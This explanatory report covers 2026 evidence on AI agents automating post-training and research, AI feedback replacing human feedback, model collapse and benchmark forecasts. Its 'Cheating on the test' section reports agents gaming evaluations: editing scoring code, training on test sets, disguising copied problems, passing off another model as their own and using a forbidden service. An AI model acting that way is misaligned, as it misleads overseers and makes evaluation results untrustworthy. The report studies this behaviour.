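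*TrainExplorer* addresses this by building more of the research process into the software around the model. One agent consults a library of more than 300 papers and lists possible strategies. Others propose a change, carry it out and analyse the result, altering only one component at a time to identify what made the difference. With the Chinese model GLM-5.2, this system scored 39.0%, while the same model scored 31.7% in Anthropic's general-purpose Claude Code software. The system switched strategies 37.5% of the time, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code. On one base model, removing the planning step lowered the score from 37.8% to 32.5%.

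The improvement is real, but people supplied the habit of considering alternatives that the agents lacked, so GPT-5.6 Sol's lower score in ordinary coding software is arguably better evidence of whether agents can do post-training alone. Researchers are also trying to train models to do post-training. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a system that creates post-training exercises and records agents' attempts as training data for better agents.

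### Cheating on the test

In early trials of *PostTrainBench*, one agent edited the evaluation code to inflate its score, and another downloaded a finished model instead of training the base model. Rank and colleagues tightened the instructions and had an AI judge inspect each run's code and data. When they later tested more agents, the judge still raised 23 flags across five agents for training on test material.

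Some agents cheated blatantly. MiniMax M2.5 trained on the entire graduate science test, repeated ten times, and wrote in a code comment that the purpose was to overfit to the test. Claude Opus 4.6 copied programming problems from a test into its training data and, in one case, changed the function names, which disguised the copying. After several failed training attempts, Kimi K2.5 submitted a developer's finished model as its own.

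About two and a half hours into a run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max wrote that it was not allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's paid service. After hours of poor results, it used the service to generate data anyway. Rank and colleagues suspect that the rule was no longer in the text the model could process at once, which would make this more a failure of memory than a deliberate violation.

When the judge flags a run for cheating, the run receives the untrained model's score, which lowers the agent's average. Cheating that the judge misses would inflate the results. Opus 4.6 had both the best score in the March paper and the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues see a link between capability and rule-breaking, but the evidence for it is weak because Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with no flags.

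### A company's own model

The clearest example from inside a company is OpenAI's account of GPT-5.6 Sol post-training a smaller model, Luna. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, a researcher gave Sol a "fairly under-specified prompt", telling it to find the right training configurations, choose suitable chips, launch the training script and check that everything was running. Kathy Shi, an OpenAI researcher, said a team of senior researchers might previously have done this work, and that the automated researcher now felt "pretty close".

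This is a much bigger job than anything in *PostTrainBench*, since Luna is a commercial product. But the instructions suggest that the training script already existed and that Sol's task was to configure and run it. Most of that work belongs under Run, rather than Design or Decide, in Epoch AI's list of research activities. In *PostTrainBench*, agents devise their own training recipe, but they only need to improve a small model on one test. Neither case involves an agent working out how to turn a large base model into a good general assistant.

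OpenAI's formal safety assessment was also more restrained than its publicity. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that OpenAI advertised Sol's work on Luna as saving researchers several weeks, yet left it out of the 81-page *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which covers the models' capabilities and risks. In the card, OpenAI concludes that none of the GPT-5.6 models reaches its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

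### AI-written papers in peer review

In October 2024 the State of AI Report predicted that, within a year, a major machine-learning conference or workshop would accept a paper generated by an "AI Scientist". *The Calls We Got Right*, also from State of AI Report, counts this prediction as correct, citing a paper by AI Scientist-v2, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI. Sakana submitted three of the system's papers for blind review at a workshop at the 2025 ICLR conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana then withdrew it, as it had agreed with the organisers in advance.

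A withdrawn paper may not count as accepted on a strict reading, but there was another candidate before the deadline. Intology reported that ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing, had accepted a paper from its system Zochi for the main proceedings. People helped to prepare that manuscript, review it internally and answer the reviewers, so it was less purely an AI's work. The prediction fails only if it requires both formal acceptance and no human help, which seems stricter than its wording, so the verdict is "met on time".

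The result is weak evidence that AI can do good research, because peer review is a noisy test. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments at NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, in which two committees judged the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have failed in a second round of review. Developers can also submit many papers and report only the successes. If a mediocre paper has a 30% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one of three gets in is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. With ten papers, it is 97%. Sakana disclosed all three of its submissions, but other developers don't have to do the same.

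A reviewer who sees only the paper may not notice that its experiments are faulty. *Into the Unknown* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which about 80% of coding-agent tasks had fabricated or invalid results. The rate may well be lower for current agents.

More recent systems also choose their own research questions. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a coding agent with written instructions produced five papers without research input from people. AI reviewers rated them as favourable or borderline for a workshop but below main conference standard, with low marks for novelty and generality. Nobody had checked those ratings against human decisions, so they are weak evidence of how the papers would do in real peer review.

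### Six days on an unpublished question

Kirgis and colleagues wanted a harder test than blind review, so they ran what they call a "shadow evaluation". They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, then had researchers who had written the papers grade the results. The agents could not look up the answers, and the graders had spent months on the same problems.

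One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when new data no longer resemble the data that a model for tables relies on. Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 in the general-purpose agent software OpenClaw. It had six days, $3,000 to spend on Anthropic's models, additional credit for chips, and full access to the web and a computer. It could send drafts to AI reviewers.

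The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. People stepped in three times, to fix a bug in OpenClaw, extend the deadline by a day and request a more readable rewrite, but they didn't help with the research. This is encouraging evidence for Lambert's forecast of an automated research engineer, though engineering at a frontier company involves far larger systems.

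The research was poor. On a six-point scale, the graders gave the personas paper a 2 ("Reject") and the paper on tables a 1 ("Strong Reject"). David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute called the experiments in the personas paper "bizarre, and hard to understand". Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto objected that the agent that wrote the paper on tables had tried a few signals from inside a model without success and concluded that no such signal could work.

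Both graders found the agents' initial ideas similar to their own early approaches, but the agents tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped them too soon. The personas agent had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The agents in *PostTrainBench* behaved similarly, but poor choices were harder to detect here because there was no test score.

Criticism did not help the agents much either. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' own reviewing tool rejected every draft across some fifteen rounds, and its reviews included many of the objections that the human graders later made. The reviews listed serious flaws alongside minor ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. They narrowed their claims and added caveats when they should have redesigned the experiments. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for AI models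 unspent, and both papers exceeded the conference's length limit.

The agents did produce some interesting minor findings. For example, training a model on harmful answers can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, but the personas agent found that training only on the style of such answers did not have this effect.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had also developed their own answers to the same questions, which could have made them less receptive to a different approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex to check whether the model or the software had caused the failures, and they saw nearly all the same ones. They plan to test more papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

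Agents do much better when a computer can score each attempt. Kirgis and colleagues list several cases from 2026 in which agents beat human experts, including at speeding up the training of a small language model and at using a weaker model to train a stronger one. How much such successes could advance AI development depends on how much of that work consists of improving a known score, which Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know. If most of it does, AI could take over a large part of the work without ever writing a good paper on an open question. But the weaknesses in the shadow evaluations matter a great deal if progress depends on a few people choosing the right direction.

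Before sharing any results, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve of their collaborators to predict how the agents would do. The median forecast gave a 30% chance of a "Weak Accept" or better, and neither paper came close, for a Brier score of 0.09. The median forecast gave a 60% chance that the agents would produce something that interested the original authors, which they did, for a Brier score of 0.16. Both scores are better than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have received, although two questions are too few to establish much skill. Ten of the twelve correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid, and half wrongly expected them to review their own work productively.

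## Did synthetic data and AI feedback replace human feedback?

To judge the agents' papers, Kirgis and colleagues needed researchers who had spent months on the same questions. AI developers also need human judgement to train their models, and they buy large amounts of it. People write example answers for models to imitate, compare models' answers, and set the tasks and standards that define a good answer. Since 2022, several papers have shown AI doing parts of this work. Some forecasters expected synthetic data, which a model or program produces, to replace the human work entirely. Others predicted that good text would run out, or that models trained on other models' output would get worse.

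### From a comparison to a trained model

Training on human feedback normally begins with a model that developers have fine-tuned on written examples. The model gives two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Developers typically collect tens of thousands of these comparisons.

They then train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Nobody knows the "right" score for an answer, so the reward model learns only from people's choices. For a prompt *x*, a preferred answer *y₁* and a rejected answer *y₂*, training tries to reduce the loss

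−log σ(*r*(*x*, *y₁*) − *r*(*x*, *y₂*)).

Here *r* is the score, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) converts the gap between two scores into the probability that a person would prefer the first answer. If the preferred answer scores one point higher, the probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31, using natural logarithms. If it scores one point lower, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The model answers many new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for straying far from the starting model, because the reward model only roughly approximates human preferences and a model trained hard against it learns to exploit its mistakes. People never see most of these answers. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) point out in *Constitutional AI* that even ordinary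 training on human feedback therefore gets its immediate signal from an AI.

With AI feedback, a model picks the better answer in the first step. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google showed a language model two answers and recorded the probabilities it gave to "1" and "2". Because the order of the answers affects which one a model picks, they ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results. They estimated that AI labelling cost less than a tenth as much as human labelling. In a shorter version, they dropped the reward model and had the language model score each answer directly during reinforcement learning.

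AI and human raters make different kinds of mistakes. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human feedback as noisy but low in bias, and AI feedback as the reverse. Noise is easier to fix than bias. If five people each pick the better answer 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 84% of the time. A model that wrongly favours long answers will probably do so every time if asked five times, and training on its feedback will pass the preference on.

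### Rewards from a program

For some tasks, developers need neither a human rater nor an AI one. A program can check whether a mathematics answer is correct or whether code passes its tests. An attempt gets a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. If a model tries a problem eight times and succeeds three times, reinforcement learning makes the three successful attempts more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, treats these "verifiable rewards" and AI feedback as separate alternatives to human preferences.

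This removes the rater, but someone still has to supply the problem and the test. A poorly designed test rewards bad work, much as some agents in *PostTrainBench* raised their scores by cheating. No simple program can check whether a legal memo is sound or whether medical advice would reassure a frightened patient. For such work, an expert can write a checklist that an AI judge applies thousands of times, so the expert rates fewer answers but still decides what a good one is.

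### What the papers claimed

People sometimes cite three papers as if they had announced the end of human feedback. Their wording was more careful.

In December 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that their method "partially replaces" training on human feedback. They had a model criticise and rewrite its own harmful answers according to written principles, then fine-tuned a model on the revisions. Next, an AI judge compared pairs of answers for harmlessness. Contract workers who tested the resulting model found it less harmful than a model trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

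That comparison was not entirely fair to human feedback. When Anthropic collected the older labels, it had asked workers for the more harmless answer, which rewarded replies such as "I can't answer that". For the new tests, it told workers to prefer answers that explained their objections. Some of the new model's advantage may therefore have come from the change in instructions. Too much training also made the AI-trained model add phrases like "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to hostile prompts.

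Lee and colleagues compared AI and human feedback more directly by having people judge the final models. In the 2024 version of their paper, people preferred summaries from the model trained on AI feedback to those from a model trained on neither kind of feedback 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the model trained on human feedback. For helpful conversation, the figures were 63% and 64%. Neither difference was statistically significant. AI feedback did better on harmlessness, with 88% of answers rated harmless, compared with 76% for human feedback and 64% for the model trained on neither.

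These results are strong, but they come from a small model and three fairly simple tasks. On another dataset, neither kind of feedback gave a meaningful improvement once Lee and colleagues corrected for answer length. Combining AI and human labels also did no better than human labels alone. According to the survey cited above, AI feedback can match human feedback on summaries and dialogue, but a biased or overconfident judge can distort the goal of training.

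In January 2024, Meta researchers went a step further by having a model judge its own answers (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024, *Self-Rewarding Language Models*). They had a version of Llama 2 write four answers to each new prompt and score them out of five. They then trained it to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest, and repeated the process with the improved model. The share of test prompts on which it beat GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 15.4% after one round and 20.4% after two. GPT-4, another OpenAI model, judged each comparison.

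The model did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues inferred that the training mainly helped it use what it already knew, and they expected the effect to level off in practice. They also argued that superhuman agents would need superhuman feedback, but gave no date.

| Paper | What AI supplied | What people still supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness | 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness, 42,496 hostile prompts, 16 principles and the final tests |
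| Lee and colleagues | The comparisons used for AI feedback | Example summaries and the final tests |
| Yuan and colleagues | Answers and scores for 10,906 training pairs | 3,200 example answers, and the rankings used to select 1,630 examples of scoring |

The table understates the human contribution to Meta's experiment. Llama 2-Chat wrote the new prompts, and Meta had trained that model on more than a million human annotations.

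All three papers get the verdict "cannot be scored" as forecasts of replacement, because none gave a date by which human feedback would become unnecessary. Bai and colleagues came closest to a testable prediction, writing that, on current trends, models with more than 52 billion weights would rival reward models trained on human labels at spotting the better answer. Google's results are consistent with this prediction, but it had no deadline either.

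### "Soon all data will be synthetic"

At an event in May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was "pretty confident that soon all data will be synthetic data", according to Al-Sibai's *AI Developers Are Already Quietly Training AI Models Using AI-Generated Data*. Aidan Gomez, the head of the AI company Cohere, called human-made data "extremely expensive" and said that companies were already using synthetic data without advertising it.

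"Soon" is vague, but three years is generous in this field, which puts the deadline at May 2026. Taken literally, the prediction was wrong, because AI companies were still paying large sums for human-made data that summer. If Altman meant only that nearly all training text would be synthetic by volume, scoring the prediction would require a breakdown of companies' training data, which they rarely publish. Al-Sibai called the remark a quip, and it would be unfair to treat it as a considered forecast.

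Altman later said in an interview at the AI for Good Global Summit that quality was what mattered, and that both people and machines could produce bad data, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says OpenAI has enough data to train the next generation*. This is easier to defend than his earlier claim, but it isn't a prediction of how much data would come from each.

In a press release, the market research company Gartner (2023) predicted that 60% of data for AI would be synthetic by 2024, up from 1% in 2021. Tech Brew (2022) had already reported this forecast in April 2022, and Gartner was still repeating it seventeen months before the end of 2024. Going from 1% to 60% would mean that the ratio of synthetic to real data had grown about 150-fold in three years.

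The verdict is "cannot be scored" because Gartner did not specify whether to count files, records or bytes, and the choice could decide the answer. A few hours of simulated driving video take up more space than millions of synthetic bank transactions. Gartner also meant much more by synthetic data than text from a language model. Its interview *Is Synthetic Data the Future of AI?* (2022) includes simulated financial markets and data for training automatic checkouts. The interview also contains a longer-range forecast that synthetic data will "completely overshadow" real data in AI models by 2030, which is not yet due and has the same problem.

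Sales figures would be easier to check. Tech Brew cited an estimate by the analytics firm Cognilytica that the synthetic data market was worth $110 million in 2021 and would reach $1.15 billion by 2027. That forecast is not yet due either. Sales figures would also leave out much of the synthetic data that matters for frontier models, because a company with its own language model has little reason to buy such data.

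### The forecasts that text would run out

Interest in synthetic data grew partly from a fear that human data would run out. In November 2022, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues projected in *Will we run out of ML data?*, written for Epoch AI, that language models would exhaust the stock of high-quality text "before 2026". They expected lower-quality text to last until some time between 2030 and 2050.

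The forecast came from drawing two curves, one for the size of training datasets and one for the amount of text available, and finding where they crossed. For high-quality text, the median crossing point was around mid-2024 if datasets kept growing at their historical rate, and slightly earlier if they grew in line with computing power. The 90% interval for the historical projection ended in September 2025. The press later simplified the forecast, and a 2024 article on PBS described it as a "2026 cutoff".

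Epoch AI's projection of demand was quite good. In 2022 it put the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens (a token is a word or word fragment), and by 2024 the largest training datasets had reached roughly that size. But the text had not run out, because the estimate of supply was far too low. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) raised it to about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

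The estimated stock of training text grew for two reasons. The original estimate assumed that good data was about half ordinary web pages and half carefully chosen material such as books and scientific papers. Researchers then found that well-filtered web text could work better than the chosen material, which made the usable stock five times as large. Other research showed that a model could train on the same text several times without much harm, which raised the effective stock by another factor of two to five.

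The verdict on the 2022 forecast is "missed". In the full paper behind the revision, Villalobos and colleagues estimate that datasets grow about 2.4 times a year. At that rate, a dataset of 10 trillion tokens in 2024 would grow to 58 trillion in 2026, only a fifth of the central estimate of the stock.

Taken at face value, the 90% interval left about a 5% chance that the text would last beyond September 2025, so the log score is −4.3 bits and the Brier score is 0.90. These scores are terrible but somewhat unfair. Villalobos and colleagues had called their own assumptions "unrealistic" because the projections left out major improvements in the use of data, and such improvements kept the supply from running out. They also gave only a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training by 2040, a forecast that is not yet due. Readers who remembered only "before 2026"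 got a much more alarming message than Epoch AI believed.

The 2024 revision gives a median date of 2028 for full use of the stock of text, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. This prediction is not yet due. The median follows from the growth rate, since going from 10 trillion to 300 trillion tokens at 2.4 times a year takes just under four years. The text could run out sooner if developers train smaller models on more data, which makes the models cheaper to run. With five times the usual ratio of data to model size, it would last until 2027.

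Developers have also looked beyond public web pages. Fortune (2025) mentions private information, deals with publishers, and a report that OpenAI's employees had transcribed podcasts and YouTube videos. Villalobos told the journal *Nature* that he did not think anyone at the large AI companies was panicking. In the 2024 revision, he and his co-authors expected that efforts to get around the shortage would succeed, though they considered synthetic data reliable only in fairly narrow areas like mathematics and coding. In those areas, a program can discard wrong answers.

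### Would models decay on their own output?

Training on synthetic text risked ruining models, which would have been worse than running out of text. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, July 2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues found that "indiscriminate use" of model-generated content in training caused irreversible defects, which they named model collapse.

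When models are trained on text written by earlier models, rare things disappear first. Suppose a fact appears in one of every thousand sentences, and a model writes a thousand sentences to train its successor. The chance that none of them contains the fact is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. If the successor learns only from those sentences, it cannot recover what they leave out. Its own output may lose something else, and after enough rounds little variety remains.

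Shumailov and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a small language model on Wikipedia text, then fine-tuning each new generation on the previous generation's output. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the original model continued with text about church architecture. The fifth-generation model continued the same passage with text about something that had been translated into more than 100 languages.

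In another version of the experiment, every generation kept a random 10% of the original text, and the damage was minor. News coverage of the paper often left this out, as did an older claim in *Scientific American* that AI-generated text becomes "poisonous" to a model "even in small quantities".

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, had already challenged the assumption that new data replaces old data. They trained a series of small language models on children's stories. Errors increased when each model was trained only on its predecessor's stories, but stayed level or fell when the researchers added the new stories to the old ones.

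A simple mathematical model explains the difference. Suppose each generation fits a straight-line relationship to data, then uses it to produce noisy data for the next. If the new data replaces the old, every generation adds the same amount of error, *c*, so the total after *n* generations is *cn*. If the data accumulates, the new material is a shrinking part of the whole, and the total is at most about

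*c*(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²),

which never exceeds 1.65*c* however many generations follow. After ten generations, the error is 10*c* with replacement and no more than 1.55*c* with accumulation.

The experiments are weaker evidence than one might expect from the mathematics. The largest language model had 125 million weights, a tiny fraction of the number in a frontier model. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories, so the experiment tested the effect of keeping the original data, not human-written data in particular. In a similar test with pictures of faces, errors still rose slowly when data accumulated, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

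Part of the dispute is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one case, a measure of error doubled and then levelled off. One group called this collapse because the model had become worse, while another group looking at the same graph disagreed because the error had stopped growing. They concluded that the most dramatic scenarios were "readily avoidable", but that the loss of rare data was a real threat. Two of the four, Rylan Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo, had also worked on the accumulation study, so this confirmation is not fully independent.

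Researchers still disagreed in 2026 about when training on synthetic data causes model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) argues that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse and that recovery is then nearly impossible. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a theoretical result in which a model stops improving as its dataset grows if as little as 0.1% of the data is synthetic, but it accepts that developers can avoid catastrophe by accumulating data carefully. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) attributes collapse to contamination from unstable sources. In its mathematical framework, a model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if the model that produced the data learned from stable sources.

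This last result seems closest to what developers do. They usually filter a model's output before using it in the next training run, keeping the programs that pass their tests and the answers that a judge prefers. This selection adds information that the unfiltered output did not contain.

The finding by Shumailov and colleagues is rated "cannot be scored" as a prediction because it described what happens if developers use synthetic data carelessly, and it gave no date. The popular version, that models would get worse as AI-written text spread across the web, has no date either, but it looks poor so far because models have kept improving as that text has spread. Shumailov and colleagues also expected data from genuine human interaction to become more valuable, and this less famous prediction has held up better.

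### What developers still pay people for

By 2026, developers were generating synthetic data on a very large scale. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), a paper on Nvidia's software for generating it, cites a guide to producing "trillions" of tokens and a note on the synthetic personas behind Nvidia's Nemotron models. If human feedback had become unnecessary, the companies that sell it should have been struggling.

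Synthetic data and AI feedback did not replace human feedback. Mercor, a San Francisco company, recruits lawyers, doctors, writers and researchers to help train and test AI models. Its revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of a report by The Information. About 91% of that revenue, or some $560 million, came from companies that build foundation models (large general-purpose models), including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors, or roughly $410 million over the same period.

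Investors expect the demand to last. In November 2026, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, announced that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its value a year before (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). He argues that the need for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models become more capable. He has a commercial interest in saying so, because Mercor sells that knowledge, but his customers' spending also supports the claim. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that the company also hopes to win business from Chinese model developers.

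Mercor competes with Scale AI, Surge AI and Handshake AI, so its growth could come partly from taking their business. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mercor itself lost Meta as a client because of a security breach. More importantly, spending on people can rise while their share of the data falls. If a company doubles what it pays experts and produces ten times as much synthetic data, human work becomes a smaller part of training but is still needed.

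No forecaster gave separate dates for the different kinds of human work, so the verdicts below apply Altman's remark, with its May 2026 deadline, to each kind.

The verdict for ratings is "missed". AI judges could match ordinary raters on simple tasks by 2024, and they may well make most comparisons today because they cost a tenth as much. But developers still pay for human ratings that require a specialist, such as a lawyer or a doctor. 茄子 describes such evaluation as a large part of the work Mercor's contractors do and lists expert preference data as a speciality of Surge AI.

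The prediction cannot be scored for written examples, because the available figures do not separate example answers from tasks and tests. Firms like Handshake AI still sell material made by experts. Replacement has probably gone furthest with written examples, though, because a model that already follows instructions well can write most routine ones itself. Models can produce examples in enormous numbers, and the agents that fine-tune models often write their own training data.

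The verdict is "missed" for expert tasks and standards, where the evidence is clearest. Program-checked rewards have, if anything, made expert work more valuable, because a model can attempt a problem thousands of times but somebody has to devise a problem worth attempting. In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, a start-up that builds simulated software in which models practise tasks and receive rewards. Some researchers think such environments could replace human feedback in certain settings. The environments could reduce the need for raters, but people would still have to choose the tasks and define success, at least until models can do that well too.

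Mercor has told investors that AI developers' share of its revenue will fall below a third by 2030, because it plans to sell more to start-ups and to large companies outside AI. It is too early to check that forecast, which could come true even if AI developers never cut their spending.

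## How accurate were forecasts of benchmark scores and task length?

In late 2024 AI Digest, a website about AI progress, collected forecasts that had a date and a test, unlike most of the predictions about human feedback. Its survey had eleven questions about the end of 2025, five of them on benchmark scores, and 421 people took part. Most participants came through AI Digest's posts on X and its monthly newsletter, according to Epoch AI, which analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

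The forecasters were an unusual group. About 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, though four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best known scores on two of the five benchmarks. The pace ratios below start from the scores after that announcement.

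| Benchmark | What the AI has to do | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result | Pace ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Improve machine-learning code | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real problems in Python projects | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 0.56 |
| Cybench | Solve professional hacking-competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.74 |
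| OSWorld | Do simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.35 |
| FrontierMath | Solve extremely hard mathematics problems | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 1.04 |

The median forecast is a central estimate, not a minimum, so how far the result was from it is more informative than whether the result reached it. On RE-Bench and FrontierMath, the median was almost exactly right. On SWE-bench Verified, it was only seven points too high, but models had so little room left to improve that this meant progress was little more than half as fast as forecast.

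Some forecasters expected scores on SWE-bench Verified to approach 90% soon, because benchmarks tend to saturate quickly once scores start climbing and because AI companies work hard on this one. Epoch AI found both arguments sensible and was slightly puzzled that they failed. Flawed questions probably don't explain the shortfall, since they make up only 5% to 10% of the test, and 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model. AI Futures Project acknowledges that *AI 2027* also predicted too high a score, 85% by mid-2025, when the best was 74.5%.

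Forecasts were least accurate for Cybench. Judging from the few dozen explanations that forecasters wrote, some thought the test looked hard and did not extrapolate from the existing trend. Others expected companies to withhold high scores, which could draw unwelcome attention to their models' hacking abilities.

The overall median forecast for FrontierMath makes the forecasters look slightly more accurate than they were, because it combined two errors in opposite directions. Before o3, their median was about 30% below the eventual score, and afterwards it was about 10% above. The OSWorld result is also less reliable than it appears, because the benchmark's maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025.

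Some participants also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Across the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of these ranges contained it, from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified. That is very good calibration, but it is based on only five questions, and a surprising result on any one of them could have made most participants' ranges miss together.

### Did short timelines help?

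People who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later, but their forecasts were no more accurate. On Epoch AI's accuracy measure, where higher is better and individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2, the early group averaged −0.014 on the benchmark questions and the late group averaged 0.059. This small difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

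Two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who co-founded the company Mechanize and has argued that machines able to replace workers are decades away. Much of their disagreement is about how well benchmarks measure that ability, which a year of benchmark results can't settle.

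Several AI Futures Project staff did well. The project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists Jonas Vollmer in 10th place out of 413, Thomas Larsen in 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo in 41st. All three did worst on a benchmark where they overestimated progress, which was SWE-bench Verified for Vollmer and RE-Bench for Larsen and Kokotajlo.

### What RE-Bench tests

Of the benchmarks in the survey, RE-Bench most closely resembles AI development. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, built it from seven machine-learning problems, such as fine-tuning the old language model GPT-2 or making code run faster on an AI chip. The agent gets a working program and tries to improve it as much as possible.

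One problem may be about speed and another about accuracy, so METR converts the results to a common scale. The starting program scores 0 and a solution by human experts scores 1. If the starting program gets 40 points and the experts' solution gets 60, a program that gets 62 scores 1.1. The benchmark score is the average over the problems.

The best AI finished 2025 somewhat ahead of the experts' solutions. The top score was 1.13, by Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if anyone had tested them. On the forecasting website Metaculus, 16 people had given a combined estimate of only 0.933 for the same question (*What will be the best normalized score achieved*, 2024). Some survey participants forecast too high, at more than 1.82, which is the average of METR's estimated maximum scores for the seven problems.

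A score above 1 on RE-Bench does not show that AI can do AI research. Each task comes with a chosen problem, a working program and a measure of improvement, and the agent can quickly test whether an idea raises its score. Real research at an AI company involves millions of lines of code and many tasks in parallel, and researchers may wait a long time to learn whether an idea works. Agents can do very well on tasks like RE-Bench's but badly at real research, as Kirgis and colleagues found when they gave agents open questions from unpublished papers.

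### Model autonomy and revenue

Forecasters also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' "autonomy" from low to medium. Under the company's 2023 safety framework, this category included a model's ability to improve itself and to avoid being shut down. The median forecast was 65%, and OpenAI raised the rating, which gives a Brier score of 0.12. The forecast was partly about what OpenAI would decide to announce, and a "medium" rating requires much less than the ability to do AI research unaided.

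The forecasts missed most strikingly on revenue. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (one month's revenue times twelve) was $16 billion, but the true figure was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of forecasters' 80% ranges contained it.

Part of the error came from the survey form, which listed the starting revenue as $4.7 billion, based on an OpenAI figure from August 2024. The actual figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given $21.8 billion if applied to $6.4 billion. The outdated figure therefore accounts for about two-fifths of the gap. The rest arose because revenue grew nearly fivefold in a year, while many forecasters had assumed it would double or triple.

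The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has suggested that models are becoming more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful only at the slower rate people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI thinks the survey largely supports this, except possibly on revenue. Even a group with unusually high expectations of AI had predicted that AI companies would earn only about half as much as they did.

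### How METR measures task length

Benchmarks with a maximum score are awkward for forecasting because models soon score near the maximum. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed a measure with no upper limit, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that an AI completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a human expert takes.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR has more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of them, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task. METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

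P(success) = σ(*β* log₂(*h*/*t*)).

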